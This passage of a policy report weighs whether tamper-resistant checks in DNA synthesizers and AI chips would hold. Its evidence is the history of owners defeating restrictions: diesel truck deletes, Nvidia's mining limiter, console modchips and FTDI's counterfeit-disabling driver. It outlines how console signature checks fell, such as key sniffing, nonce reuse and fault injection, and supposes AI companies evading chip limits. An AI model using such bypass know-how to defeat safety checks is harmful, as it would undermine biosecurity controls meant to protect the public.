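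It is too early to tell whether the fine has made Temu's chargers safer. The drop in customs refusals, from 20 items per million in 2022 to 9.7 in 2025, does not show improvement, because officers were checking a much smaller share of imports. To measure the fine's effect, the Commission would have to repeat the test purchases, using the same selection method, after Temu had made its changes.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

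So far, CE marks on most electronics have had little to do with software security. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, adds software security to the CE requirements for nearly all products that can connect to another device or network. From September 11, 2026, its timetable requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The main security requirements apply from December 11, 2027.

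Most manufacturers will be able to assess their own products, as they do under other CE rules. But the act requires an outside assessment for some products whose failure would be especially serious, including firewalls and tamper-resistant microcontrollers. The board in a certified synthesizer might well contain a tamper-resistant microcontroller.

The act would help make such a chip secure, but it doesn't require any machine to contain one. Products on the market before December 2027 are mostly exempt from the main requirements unless someone substantially modifies them, so the act would mostly leave out old machines too. The act is also meant to protect owners from attackers, while a mandate has to work even when the owner tries to get around it.

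### What a mandate could copy

UL's procedure is the best model for approving certified synthesizers. An outside laboratory would test the design, and inspectors would visit the factory to confirm that the boards still matched the tested design. The authority should also buy machines anonymously from every kind of seller, as GAO and the consumer groups did, and run the harmless test job on each. If it chose the sellers at random, it could compare failure rates from year to year.

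A printed mark should not be the main proof of certification. The authority could keep a public database like the FCC's, but with an entry for each machine rather than each model, and let buyers check the machine by attestation. A marketplace could hold a buyer's payment until the synthesizer answers a challenge correctly. This would protect buyers who might otherwise be deceived by a false mark.

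Someone within reach of the law also has to lose money when a look-alike gets through. The authority could require every importer to have a local office and pay a deposit, and treat a marketplace as the importer if no one else qualified. With only 10,000 synthesizers in a country, customs officers could inspect every declared machine, which they could never do with chargers.

Undeclared controller boards are harder to catch. A board without a proof check fits in a small parcel, and it could have genuine CE, FCC and UL marks, because none of those standards requires the check.

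## Why owners buy uncertified devices

People who order a board without a proof check usually want to avoid the check's effects, such as blocked jobs, a slower machine or higher running costs. Some owners of trucks, graphics cards, tractors, printers and drones have removed similar restrictions built in by manufacturers, but there is a good count of these removals only for trucks.

### Half a million diesel pickups

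A modern diesel pickup has filters and catalysts that clean its exhaust, and software that turns on a warning light if one of them fails. To "delete" a truck, a mechanic replaces these parts with plain pipe and loads new engine software, called a tune, that keeps the light off. Some owners do this for more power or better fuel economy, and others to stop paying for maintenance. Glen Kedzie of the American Trucking Associations said in Transport Topics' *EPA Steps Up Efforts to Catch Emissions Tampering* that truckers do it for the cost savings.

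The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates in *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) that 557,478 trucks had their emissions controls removed between 2009 and 2019. It based the estimate on sales records it had collected during investigations. Makers of tunes, the software used to defeat emissions checks, generally lock each copy to one truck, often by its identification number, to stop customers from sharing it. EPA therefore counted each sale as one truck.

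EPA had manufacturers' own figures for 18 product lines. For another 27 it had only distributors' records, so it guessed that these covered 25, 50 or 75 percent of sales and scaled them up. If the records showed 1,000 tunes and EPA assumed they covered half the sales, it counted 2,000. Without scaling, the count was 352,109 trucks, so scaling accounts for more than a third of the total.

The full estimate equals about 15 percent of the 3.8 million diesel pickups from 2003 or later that were registered in 2016, and the confirmed sales equal 9 percent. These percentages are rough because some of the trucks EPA counted were built after 2016 and others had probably been scrapped by then. EPA warned that neither figure measures how common tampering is. It had no data for 12 more product lines, and it left out trucks with only some of their controls disabled.

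Owners had the emissions controls removed or disabled on about half of these trucks by age three and on more than 85 percent by age eight, so most weren't doing it because the equipment had worn out. In EPA's tests, trucks altered this way emitted 30 to 300 times as much nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs and help form smog.

### Fines, prosecutions and pardons

The Clean Air Act forbids anyone, including the owner, to remove a vehicle's emission controls, but EPA has mostly pursued the companies that make, sell and install the tunes that disable them. In fiscal years 2020 through 2023, EPA finished 172 civil cases, with $55.5 million in penalties, and 17 criminal cases, with prison sentences totaling 54 months. Even if all the civil penalties had been for the half million altered pickups, they would have averaged only about $100 per truck.

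EPA then left these devices off its top enforcement priorities for 2024 through 2027, according to *Aftermarket Defeat Devices Removed From EPA's Top Enforcement Priorities List* in SEMA News, which the parts makers' trade association publishes. EPA still brought large cases. Its *North Carolina Auto Parts Seller and its Owner to Pay $10M* (2024) announced a settlement with Rudy's Performance Parts that included criminal fines.

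In January 2026, the Justice Department told prosecutors to drop the criminal cases. CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* reports that the order could affect more than a dozen pending cases and more than 20 investigations. The department had adopted an argument from the appeal of Tracy Coiteux, a repair shop owner convicted by a jury. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2024) says the jury heard that she and her husband routinely told employees to delete trucks' emissions controls. Her lawyers argued that the Clean Air Act makes it a crime to tamper with monitoring equipment only if the law requires people to maintain it, and that a truck's diagnostic software doesn't meet that condition. EPA's career lawyers disagreed, but the government dismissed the case before the appeals court could decide.

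In March a court ended Rudy's probation early and canceled its unpaid criminal fines, according to the company's law firm, Sidley (2026). In July President Trump pardoned nine people convicted of Clean Air Act offenses related to tampering, as Guillén (2026) reported in *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics*.

Removing or disabling a truck's emissions controls, known as "deleting" the truck, is still illegal, and EPA can still seek civil penalties. *Lowering the Cost of Living by Promoting the Freedom to Fix*, a White House memorandum from June, asks EPA to consider giving low priority to civil cases against people who try in good faith to restore a vehicle to its original configuration, but deleting a truck takes it out of that configuration. *Freedom to Fix* (2026), a review by the law firm Arnold & Porter, concludes that the memorandum and EPA's response to it changed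 little.

EPA may make a more important change by removing a power cut from diesel trucks. Many diesel engines need a fluid that helps the catalyst remove nitrogen oxides, and if it runs out, the truck cuts its own power. This is the closest thing a truck has to a proof check. Drivers dislike it, partly because a faulty sensor can trigger it when the tank is full. EPA proposed the removal in July, according to Wolfe (2026) in *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule*.

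Eight environmental groups objected in NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026), calling the power cut the main way of ensuring compliance. They calculated that if 2 percent of heavy-duty vehicles, an assumed figure, ran without the fluid, the whole fleet's nitrogen oxide emissions from 2027 to 2055 could rise by as much as 38 percent. The calculation shows how a few noncompliant machines can cancel much of the benefit from all the others. This would be an even bigger problem with DNA synthesizers.

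### Nvidia's mining limiter

In February 2021 Nvidia released a graphics card, the RTX 3060, that cut its speed by about half when it detected software mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia added this limit because miners had been buying up cards it wanted to sell to gamers. Removing the limit would roughly double a miner's income from each card.

Nvidia said the limiter on mining speed relied on a secure handshake between the chip, its firmware and the driver (the software that connects the card to the computer). Less than three weeks after the launch, Nvidia accidentally published a test driver that turned the limiter off in some setups. It withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it. Nvidia then sold new cards with a revised limiter. By August 2021 programmers had raised these cards' mining speed from about half to about 70 percent of full speed, and in May 2022 the mining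 company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most models.

Nobody seems to have counted the unlocked cards. Once the software existed, any miner could download it, so the number depended mainly on how many people were mining. Ethereum stopped using mining four months after the software appeared. The limiter therefore worked at least partly for about 14 of the 19 months in which it mattered. That was useful for a company trying to get through a shortage, but a mandate on synthesizers would have to last much longer.

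### Tractors, printers and drones

Some tractors won't run properly after a repair until a dealer uses software to approve the new part. A farmer whose tractor stops during the harvest can lose part of a crop while waiting for the dealer. In 2017 the news site Motherboard reported that American farmers were using cracked copies of John Deere's software from Eastern Europe, but there is no reliable figure for how many did.

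Deere promised in 2023 to give farmers more access to its repair tools, and Colorado passed a law requiring manufacturers to provide such access. Manufacturers had argued that the Clean Air Act's tampering ban barred them from sharing repair tools. EPA rejected that argument in February 2026, as CDLLife's *Feds affirm 'right to repair' non-road diesel equipment for farmers and owners* reports. In July, EPA (2026) said manufacturers must give owners the repair information their own service centers receive.

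Under a mandate, a synthesizer maker could likewise use the proof check to justify locking every repair. Laboratories would then have a reason to remove the check even if they never wanted to run a forbidden job.

Printer makers put chips in ink and toner cartridges so that the printer can reject other companies' products. Makers of cheaper cartridges fit them with compatible chips, so buyers don't have to modify anything. There is no good count of these cartridges, but large retailers sell them openly. In September 2016, many HP printers began rejecting them because of a check in the printers' firmware. After complaints, HP apologized and offered firmware without the check. In 2022, the chip shortage left Canon without enough chips for its own toner cartridges, and it had to tell customers how to dismiss the resulting warnings on its copiers.

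DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, used to block flights near airports and other sensitive sites unless the pilot got permission through its system. By 2017 a Russian company was selling ways to bypass these limits, and DJI responded with firmware updates. The number of pilots who removed the limits is unknown.

In January 2025 DJI removed most of the software blocks that kept its drones out of restricted zones in the United States, as it had already done in much of Europe. Its app now shows a warning that the pilot can dismiss. DJI said that the pilot should be responsible for the flight, and that emergency services had lost time getting zones unlocked. American regulators had never required the blocks, so DJI was free to remove them. A mandate would take that choice away from the manufacturer, but legitimate users would still have the same complaints.

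### Restrictions that most owners kept

Since the mid-1970s most new American cars have had a catalytic converter, which cleans the exhaust. EPA inspectors examined ordinary cars for tampering in the 1970s and 1980s, although DieselNet's *US EPA confirms widespread emission tampering in diesel pickups* (2020) describes the later pickup estimate as apparently the first attempt anywhere to measure vehicle tampering. The inspectors typically found the converter missing from fewer than 10 percent of cars that should have had one, and less often in areas with regular inspections. Roughly one driver in ten was using leaded gasoline, which was cheaper but ruined the converter.

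Most iPhone owners also left a restriction in place, although removing it was free and easy. An iPhone normally uses a signature check to block software that Apple hasn't approved. In February 2013 a group of hackers released a program that removed the check. Reporters called it the most popular program of its kind ever, but in four days people used it on nearly 7 million devices, only 1.4 percent of the about 500 million iPhones, iPads and similar devices Apple had sold by then. Apple's store already had most of the apps that people wanted.

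American courts often order drunk drivers to install an interlock, which prevents the car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. A 2011 review led by Randy Elder of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that police rearrested drivers with an interlock installed about two-thirds less often than comparable drivers without one. The drivers had to bring the interlock in regularly for checks and could lose their license for tampering with it. But many drivers ordered to install an interlock never did, and an offender can borrow a car without one.

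### What predicts demand

The cases differ in several ways that could affect how many owners remove a restriction:

| Case | Cost of complying | Who suffers if owners don't comply | How the means of removal spreads | Regular inspections | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel pickups | Maintenance, fuel and power | Mostly strangers | Tunes and parts for each truck | In some places | About 9 to 15 percent |
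| Nvidia cards | About half of mining income | Gamers who can't find a card | Free software | No | Unknown |
| Tractors | Dealer fees and delays | Mostly dealers | Copied software | No | Unknown |
| Printers | More expensive ink | The printer maker | A chip on each cartridge | No | Unknown |
| Drones | Some blocked flights | Mostly strangers | Software and modified parts | No | Unknown |
| iPhones | Some unavailable apps | Mostly the owner | Free software | No | 1.4 percent in four days |
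| Catalytic converters | More expensive fuel | Mostly strangers | Parts for each car | In some places | Typically under 10 percent |

Three rough percentages aren't enough to separate the effects of these differences, but how much an owner loses by complying looks important. A miner with a limited card lost money every hour, while an iPhone owner might never want an app that Apple had rejected. The iPhone case also shows that a free tool creates little demand by itself. It matters most when many owners already want one, as the miners did.

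Hundreds of thousands of truck owners have disabled their emissions controls, even though the extra pollution harms other people. People are presumably more careful with safety devices that protect themselves, such as the switch that turns off a microwave oven when its door opens. The check that stops a DNA synthesizer from making a dangerous virus also protects the machine's owner, whom the virus could kill. But a laboratory that removes the check to avoid delays probably doesn't expect to make such a virus, so the risk may not deter it.

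Inspections work much better when they recur. Suppose that an inspection has a 50 percent chance of catching a synthesizer without its check. If inspectors come once a year for five years, and their chances of success are independent, the owner escapes every time with probability

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03

or about 3 percent. A single inspection that catches 90 percent of such machines would let 10 percent escape. However, the yearly inspections lose most of their value if owners know the date, because an owner could put the certified board back for the day. The visits would have to be a surprise, or the board would need sealed records showing when it had been disconnected.

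### Checks that legitimate users rarely notice

One remedy is to make complying more convenient. Verifying a signature takes a fraction of a second, so most of the inconvenience would come from waiting for approvals and from wrong refusals. A laboratory that runs 200 jobs a year would lose 20 days a year if the authority wrongly refused 5 percent of them and each appeal took two days. Cutting wrong refusals to 0.1 percent and answering appeals within an hour would reduce the loss to about one hour every five years.

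An authority that refuses fewer harmless sequences may also approve more dangerous ones. It could reduce this tradeoff by hiring enough experts to answer appeals quickly instead of loosening its rules. It could also separate the proof check from repairs, so that a laboratory could replace a broken pump without asking permission.

EPA's proposal on diesel exhaust fluid shows how hard it can be to judge the right amount of inconvenience. If trucks didn't lose power when the fluid ran out, drivers would have one less reason to remove the emissions controls, but they could also stop buying the fluid without removing anything. A more reliable sensor might be a better compromise, because it would spare drivers with full tanks from losing power.

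### Making insurance, connection or service depend on the check

The other remedy is to penalize removal. Many Android banking apps, for example, won't run on a phone that fails Google's integrity check, so an owner who modifies the phone risks losing access to them. Some owners find ways to pass the check anyway, but others decide that the modification isn't worth the trouble. Game companies similarly ban modified consoles from their online services.

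A cloud company could refuse to connect unapproved AI chips to its network. A synthesizer maker could refuse to service a machine that failed attestation, though independent repairers might do the work instead, as they did for Nvidia's restricted chips in China.

An insurer could require the check as a condition of covering a laboratory against lawsuits, and send its own inspectors. This would work for universities and companies, which usually need insurance and have a lot to lose. It would do nothing about a terrorist group, which doesn't buy liability insurance, so the reagent suppliers would still be the better control there, because the group can't make DNA without them.

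### From truck owners to laboratories

Some of this evidence should apply to a proof check with few changes. Outlawing the removal of a restriction doesn't end demand for machines without it, and companies will serve that demand if it is large enough. Someone who finds a software bypass can distribute it to every owner of the same model. The government may also lose interest in enforcement, as the US government did with criminal cases against people who disabled emissions controls on trucks.

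Any figure for the share of laboratories that would remove a check is a guess. If laboratories behaved like the owners in EPA's estimate, a country with 10,000 synthesizers would have about 1,500 without a working check. The true number could be far lower, because a laboratory has managers, employees who might report the removal, and a reputation to protect, and few laboratories would gain much from running a forbidden job.

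AI companies may resemble the miners more closely. If a limit on computing kept a company from training a model that its competitors were training, removing the limit could be worth billions of dollars. But an AI company would have to hide thousands of altered chips from its own staff and from inspectors, which no miner had to do.

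## The modchip trade and game-console signature checks

For about thirty years, companies have sold game consoles designed to run only approved software, and buyers have been able to open them at home. This is the longest test so far of mass-produced hardware that enforces a rule against its owner.

### Why console makers want the check

A modern console starts up much like a genuine Cisco switch, with each program checking the maker's signature on the next. The first program, the boot ROM, is built permanently into the main chip, and the last signature checked is the game's.

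The signature check protects the maker's income from games. The Entertainment Software Association (2025), the trade body of American game companies, told US trade officials that makers often sell consoles at "razor-thin margins or even at a loss". If a maker loses $50 on each console and earns $10 on each game, it breaks even on an owner who buys five games and loses $50 on one who plays only pirated copies. The check also forces other companies to get the maker's permission before they publish games for the console.

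The same signature check has to stop pirates, unlicensed game companies, and hobbyists who want to run their own programs (homebrew). These groups want different things, but if one of them breaks the check, that can help the others.

### How long the checks held

The times in this table for the first Xbox, the DS, the Xbox 360, the Wii and the PlayStation 3 come from *Playstation 3 Hacking*, a 2010 blog post by someone who had taken part in console hacking.

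| Console | Launched | First break came after | Kind of weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation | 1994 | A few years at most | A fixed code that a chip could imitate |
| Xbox | 2001 | 4 months | The same secret in every console |
| DS | 2004 | 6 months | Add-ons that passed as genuine game cards |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | 12 months | A mistake in the system software |
| Wii | 2006 | 1 month | A disc drive that an added chip could fool |
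| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | Almost 4 years | A mistake in the system software |
| Xbox One | 2013 | 12 years | Electrical interference with the boot ROM |
| Switch | 2017 | About a year | A mistake in the boot ROM |

Some of these times are disputed. Readers of the blog post objected that people were already playing copied games on the Xbox 360 in 2006 by altering its disc drive, a method the author had not counted.

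The first PlayStation checked its games for an access code rather than a signature. Ordinary CD recorders couldn't copy the code, as the High Court of Australia's *Stevens v Kabushiki Kaisha Sony Computer Entertainment* (2005) describes. But every game sold in a region carried the same code, so a modchip could supply it when the disc didn't. Attestation avoids this weakness by requiring a new response each time.

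Microsoft secured the first Xbox with cryptography, hiding a 128-bit key in a tiny startup program inside one of the chips. Trying every key would have taken about 10²⁰ years at 100 billion guesses a second, roughly the speed of a public code-breaking project of the time. But the console sent the key unencrypted from one chip to another whenever it started. In *Keeping Secrets in Hardware*, Huang (2002) described how he recovered it as a graduate student at MIT, in three weeks of spare time, with a custom board that cost about $50. Every Xbox used the same key, as The Register noted in *MIT grad student shows how to read Xbox security key*, so nobody had to repeat his work on another console.

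Huang mainly advised checking a public-key signature instead, which leaves no secret in the console for an owner to find. But he doubted that such a check would fit in the 512-byte startup program, and a bigger program would have taken up more of the chip. Microsoft had also left test points on the circuit board so that the factory could find faults quickly, and Huang warned that a workshop could use them to reprogram consoles. He suggested coating them, but that would have made repairs harder.

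Nintendo did no better with the Wii. After modchips had bypassed the disc drive's checks, hackers found a programming mistake that made the console accept some forged signatures. Nintendo issued one fix after another, but hackers kept getting around them.

### Linux on the PlayStation 3

The PlayStation 3 resisted hacking much longer than its rivals. *Playstation 3 Hacking* attributes this partly to Sony letting owners install the Linux operating system, which left hobbyists with little reason to attack the console. In September 2009 Sony began selling a model without this feature, and in April 2010 it removed the feature from older consoles whose owners installed an update. That August an Australian company announced a device that bypassed the console's signature check.

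The blog post argues that hobbyists, not pirates, made nearly all the important breaks until then, and that piracy followed as a side effect. Several readers who said they knew the hacking scene called this nonsense. One doubted that anyone could have developed the Australian device in the four months after the April update. I find the argument plausible for some of the most skilled hackers, but it can't explain companies that expected to sell modchips to pirates. A mandate could still apply the argument by letting laboratories write their own software for everything in a synthesizer except the proof check, so that honest programmers wouldn't need to defeat the check.

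In a December talk, *Console Hacking 2010*, bushing, marcan and sven (2010) explained how to recover a private key that Sony used to sign PlayStation 3 software. A signature of the type Sony used gives an equation with two unknowns, the private key and a number that the signer should choose afresh each time. Sony had reused the number, so two signatures gave two equations in the same two unknowns, which the hackers could solve for the key. This was worse for Sony than the defeat of a single check, because anyone with the key could sign a program as Sony.

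The authority behind a mandate could lose its key in the same way, even if it kept the key offline in a guarded room, because the mistake was visible in signatures that Sony had published. The authority would need to test its signing software as carefully as the certified devices.

### The Switch and the Xbox One

About a year after the Switch went on sale in March 2017, researchers disclosed a flaw in its boot ROM. Nintendo couldn't fix the flaw on consoles it had already sold, so it released a more secure version of the console. Modchips existed for the newer consoles too by June 2020, when *Hacking Nintendo Switch* (Pratt, 2020) reviewed them.

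Those modchips use fault injection, which briefly disturbs a processor so that it makes an error during a signature check. Even a flawless checking program fails if the processor runs it incorrectly, so a proof of security would have to cover electrical attacks too.

The Xbox One shows how long a well-designed check can last. It went largely unhacked for over a decade, while other consoles of its era were hacked earlier (Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*). OpenCritic's *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft’s “Most Secure Product Ever”* quotes Dave Weston, Microsoft's director of operating-system security, calling it "the most secure product Microsoft has ever produced". In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed a fault-injection attack on its boot ROM.

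Microsoft can't fix the flaw with an update, but Pure Xbox (2026) expects few owners to use the attack because it is so difficult. The attack also works only on the original model, not the later One S and One X, according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*. Microsoft had stopped making all versions of the console by the end of 2020, so the check held for about five years after production ended.

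Besides good engineering, weaker incentives may help explain why the Xbox One resisted hacking. Since 2016 Microsoft has let owners run their own programs in a developer mode for a small fee, so hobbyists had less reason to break the console's security. Pirates also had less to gain, because many of its games are available for PCs.

Newer consoles have had mixed results in blocking unauthorized use. Hackers ran unapproved software on the PlayStation 5 within two years of its 2020 launch, though only on consoles with older system software. Since launching the Switch 2 in June 2025, Nintendo has banned some owners from its online services for using the MIG Switch, a cartridge that can hold copied games. HotHardware's *Nintendo Switch Modder Hit With $2 Million Damages Fine In Piracy Lawsuit* says the bans seem to have affected some legitimate buyers of used goods. Nintendo's terms now allow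 it to disable a modified console remotely (Fortune, 2025).

### Designers, factories, resellers and installers

The best-documented modchip business is Team Xecuter, which had more than a dozen members around the world. Some looked for weaknesses and designed the chips, while others built websites, manufactured the products or resold them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Public voice and principal salesperson for notorious videogame piracy group sentenced*. When console makers announced new security features, the group released new devices to bypass them.

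Team Xecuter's 2018 products for the Switch were cheap compared with the console. Hackinformer listed the SX Pro, a kit with a USB device, at about $35 and the SX OS software at about $25. Customers had to buy a license to unlock the features that played pirated games, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Members of Notorious Videogame Piracy Group “Team Xecuter” in Custody*. The group also sold under several brand names, which prosecutors said helped it evade enforcement.

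Many modchips need careful soldering, so customers often pay an installer. Nintendo alleged in a complaint that Ryan Daly, an American who traded as Modded Hardware, let customers mail in their Switches and often returned them with pirated games installed, as reported in Video Games Chronicle's *Nintendo wins $2 Million settlement against Switch modchip seller*. Vendors at Frikiplaza, a shopping center in Mexico City, openly offer to modify consoles, according to the Entertainment Software Association's filing to the US government about piracy markets (2024).

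According to the same filing, console modification has declined at Frikiplaza while sales of other piracy devices have grown. Some of these are sticks or small consoles preloaded with thousands of old games, which cost between $19 and $51 at a market in Guadalajara. Buyers don't have to defeat a signature check, because these devices don't have one. A synthesizer owner might likewise build an uncertified controller if that were easier than breaking a certified one.

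### The Team Xecuter prosecution

In 2020 American prosecutors charged three people as leaders of Team Xecuter: Max Louarn of France, Yuanning Chen of China and Gary Bowser, a Canadian who ran websites that promoted the products. The IPR Center (2022), a US government body that fights piracy and counterfeiting, said the group had made tens of millions of dollars from modchips. It expected losses from the SX products alone to exceed $50 million.

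The Justice Department put the game companies' total losses at more than $65 million over nearly a decade. That estimate, like those of chipmakers' lost sales to counterfeits, depends on how many people would have paid for what they copied. The total is small for the industry, since Americans spent $59.3 billion on video games in 2024 alone, about 900 times as much.

Bowser pleaded guilty, and in February 2022 Judge Robert Lasnik sentenced him to 40 months in prison. Prosecutors had wanted 60 months and the defense 19. Bowser agreed to pay Nintendo $4.5 million in the criminal case and $10 million in a civil one. His lawyers said the group had paid him only $500 to $1,000 a month, according to TorrentFreak (2022), but Kotaku reports that they also estimated his earnings at $320,000 over seven years. Seven years at $1,000 a month comes to $84,000, so the larger figure must include other income.

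Lasnik wanted to deter other hackers, and said he would normally have given Bowser the full 60 months. Bowser told him that longer sentences wouldn't work because "there's so much money to be made from piracy that it's insignificant," according to the court transcript in Axios' *Nintendo wanted hacker's prison sentence to turn heads* (2022).

The judge also warned that Louarn could get more than ten years in prison (Nintendo Life, 2022), but American authorities would have to take him into custody first. Police arrested him in Tanzania in 2020, but a court there ruled the arrest illegal and he returned to France. Nintendo Wire reports that he denies involvement. Chen was also still free when Bowser went to prison. The prosecution therefore faced the same problem as the cases against counterfeit-chip importers, whose suppliers in Shenzhen were out of reach.

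### Cheap replacements

The IPR Center said the investigation had effectively shut down the "number one producer of modchips", but the trade continued. Other makers sold clones of Team Xecuter's chips under the name HWFly, and competition soon cut their price. According to *Picofly* (2023), an article on a console-hacking website, the clones cost about $70 in March 2023, roughly half as much as a year earlier.

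The article described an even cheaper Switch modchip. Thirteen months after Bowser's sentencing, hobbyists had released free software that turned a $3 microcontroller into a modchip, for less than $10 including the other parts. A ban on modchips can't keep such an ordinary part off the market. Nintendo's *Circumvention Products* now lists both PICOFLY and HWFLY as modchips and attributes most such products to factories in China. Older consoles also have cheap modchips. Time Extension (2024) describes a powerful one for the original Xbox, based on a board that costs about $5.

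The prosecution made developers more cautious. *Picofly* attributes much of the project's secrecy to fear of Nintendo. One programmer first released a version that wouldn't start the software that pirates wanted, then added support for it after someone partly decrypted his code. The threat of prison may have delayed the $3 modchip but didn't prevent it. Because the programmers gave their work away, cutting the profits from modchips would not have stopped them.

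### What the law protects

Countries have disagreed about whether modchips are illegal. Eddy Stevens, an Australian who sold and installed them in PlayStations, won against Sony in one court and lost in another before the case reached the High Court of Australia. Australian law banned selling devices that got around a "technological protection measure", which it defined as a measure designed to prevent or inhibit copyright infringement. Sony argued that its disc check inhibited infringement because few people would bother to copy games they couldn't play.

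In October 2005 the High Court ruled for Stevens. The PlayStation checked a disc only when someone tried to play it, and by then the illegal copying had already taken place. According to the extract in *Stevens v Kabushiki Kaisha Sony Computer Entertainment and Others*, Justice McHugh accepted that a measure could qualify if it made infringement harder but not impossible. But the disc check didn't make copying harder. Lawyers Weekly's *The chips are down for Sony* (2005) notes that the check also stopped Australians from playing cheaper games they had lawfully bought abroad. A broader definition would therefore have helped Sony keep its prices up.

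B2fxxx's *Aussie High Court rule in Playstation2 mod chip case* (2005) called the Australian decision the first modchip ruling by any country's highest court, and contrasted it with the United States, where at least two men had been jailed for installing the chips. Australia changed its law the following year to protect checks that control access to a work, with an exception for regional restrictions on games.

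Stevens would probably have lost under American law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans both bypassing measures that control access to copyrighted works and trafficking in tools for doing so. Officials consider exemptions every three years. In 2021 they allowed some circumvention for repairs, but only very narrowly for consoles (Entertainment Software Association, 2024). The association had opposed anything wider in its *Ex Parte Meeting Summary* (2021). The exemptions don't let anyone sell the tools, so they are of little use to an owner who can't make one.

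Nintendo has continued to sue sellers. Daly had agreed to stop selling such devices but carried on, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nintendo secures $2 million settlement against Switch modder*. In September 2025 Daly, who represented himself, accepted a $2 million judgment and a ban on selling them. A lawsuit can close a shop with a known American owner, but it can't take the free software out of circulation.

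These laws would not be enough for a mandate, because they protect only copyrighted works. If an owner fitted a synthesizer with a blank board and wrote new software for it, section 1201 might have no copyrighted work to protect. *Stevens* also shows the danger of defining a check by its purpose, because a court may decide that the check doesn't serve that purpose.

### Two readings of the console record

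*Playstation 3 Hacking* concludes that every popular locked-down system is eventually broken, as every console in the table was. But this claim is hard to disprove, because if a check survives, critics of the check can always say that too few people wanted to break it. The claim also makes no distinction between a free program that anyone can install and an attack that takes an expert hours on each console.

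The more hopeful reading is that a signature check can fail without many owners taking advantage of it. By 2010 companies had sold more than 145 million Wiis, Xbox 360s and PlayStation 3s, and bushing and colleagues, who had good reason to celebrate hacking, said most were just for playing games. Nobody has a reliable count of modified consoles. Losing online play is a real drawback for owners of modified consoles, although some keep an unmodified copy of the system software for going online.

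A console maker can make a good profit if most people buy their games, even if a few million don't. An authority trying to limit large AI projects could also tolerate some failures, as long as each chip took work to modify. At two hours a chip, altering 10,000 chips would take about 20,000 hours, or ten technicians working for a year. A company could afford to hire them but would have to keep all ten quiet, an obstacle that a software bypass would remove.

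A group that needs only one DNA synthesizer can spend months on a difficult attack. If synthesizers last 20 years and the check lasts as long as the Xbox One's, the group has eight years to use the attack. The authority might not know when those years began. Gaasedelen announced his attack at a conference, but a terrorist group would keep its attack secret, and a reader of the blog post claimed that an early Xbox hack had circulated privately before its public release. The times in the table are therefore upper limits on how long the checks held.

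Synthesizers have some advantages over consoles. They cost far more and few people own one, so fewer hobbyists would practice on them. A banned console can still play games offline, but a synthesizer would be useless if reagent suppliers refused to supply it. However, suppliers might not know to refuse if the attack also exposed the machine's private key, and Gaasedelen's attack on the Xbox One did give him access to its security processor.

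## Disabling counterfeit devices after sale

A manufacturer that can reach devices after selling them, through software updates or an online service, can also use that access to act against counterfeits. In 2014 the chipmaker FTDI used Windows updates to disable counterfeits of its chip, and equipment stopped working for some people who had never heard of the company.

### What the counterfeiters copied

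FTDI's FT232 chip connects a computer's USB port to equipment that uses an older, simpler serial connection. Hobbyists know it from Arduinos, which are small programmable circuit boards, but it is also common in test equipment and programming cables. Hackaday called it "probably one of the most cloned pieces of silicon on Earth".

Zeptobars' *FTDI FT232RL* (2014) compared the die of a genuine FT232 with that of a fake and found completely different designs. FTDI's chip was a dedicated circuit, while the fake was a microcontroller permanently programmed to behave like an FT232. The factory sets such a program with one of the masks, the stencils that define a chip's layers, so the counterfeiters could adapt an existing microcontroller by changing a single mask. The fake die was slightly larger than FTDI's, and each die cost roughly 10 to 15 cents to make.

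Since the dies cost about the same, the counterfeiters must have saved money elsewhere. Every USB device reports a vendor number, which the USB standards group assigns to a company, and a product number, which the company assigns to a model. Windows uses the pair to choose a driver. To sell the chip under their own name, the counterfeiters would have needed a vendor number, a driver signed by Microsoft, and advertising. They would also have had to wait for engineers to design products around the chip, which Zeptobars thought would delay large sales by two or three years. A chip that reported FTDI's numbers could go straight into existing products and use FTDI's driver.

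But this shortcut made the fakes dependent on software that FTDI controlled.

### What the 2014 driver did

By February 2014 FTDI had released a driver that recognized some fakes and made them send only zeros. Owners could get around this by going back to an older driver. A version dated August 26 was much harsher, and in the fall it began reaching people through Windows Update. It worked like this:

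1. When someone plugged in a device that reported FTDI's numbers, Windows could download and install the new driver without asking.
2. The driver told the chip to replace its product number, normally 6001, with 0000 in its permanent memory.
3. A genuine chip ignored this command because of a quirk in how it handled writes to that memory. The fake didn't have the quirk, so it obeyed.
4. The driver also wrote a value that made the memory's checksum, an error-detecting total, match the altered contents.
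5. From then on the chip reported product number 0000. Windows, Mac and Linux computers no longer recognized it, even if they had never had the new driver.

Hackaday reported that the hacker marcan worked out the method by reverse-engineering the driver. The corrected checksum is strong evidence that FTDI disabled the chips on purpose, because an accidental write would be unlikely to correct it. The driver displayed no warning. According to SparkFun's *FTDI Drivers and Counterfeit Chips*, the driver would erase the product number again if an owner restored it and plugged the device into a computer that still had the driver.

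FTDI tested for a difference in behavior because the FT232 had no private key to prove its identity. A counterfeiter who learned of the difference could remove it from the next batch. The driver also couldn't detect what was printed on the chip. Zeptobars doubted that every compatible chip carried FTDI's logo, so the driver may have disabled some lawful clones along with the counterfeits.

### Reaction and repair

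FTDI removed the driver from Windows Update on October 22, the day Hackaday's report appeared. Two days later its chief executive, Fred Dart, defended the company's "active approach" to counterfeiting but promised a new driver that would reject fakes without altering them, according to The Register's *FTDI yanks chip-bricking driver from Windows Update, vows to fight on* (2014). Microsoft said it was working with FTDI to prevent a repeat.

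Some engineers took FTDI's side. A hardware maker commenting on Hackaday's report said customers with fake chips blamed his software for the faults, which took up his time and hurt his reputation. He thought if the fakes failed outright, buyers would complain to their suppliers, who would then have to find genuine chips. His argument has some merit, because a fake that works fairly well gives people little reason to trace it.

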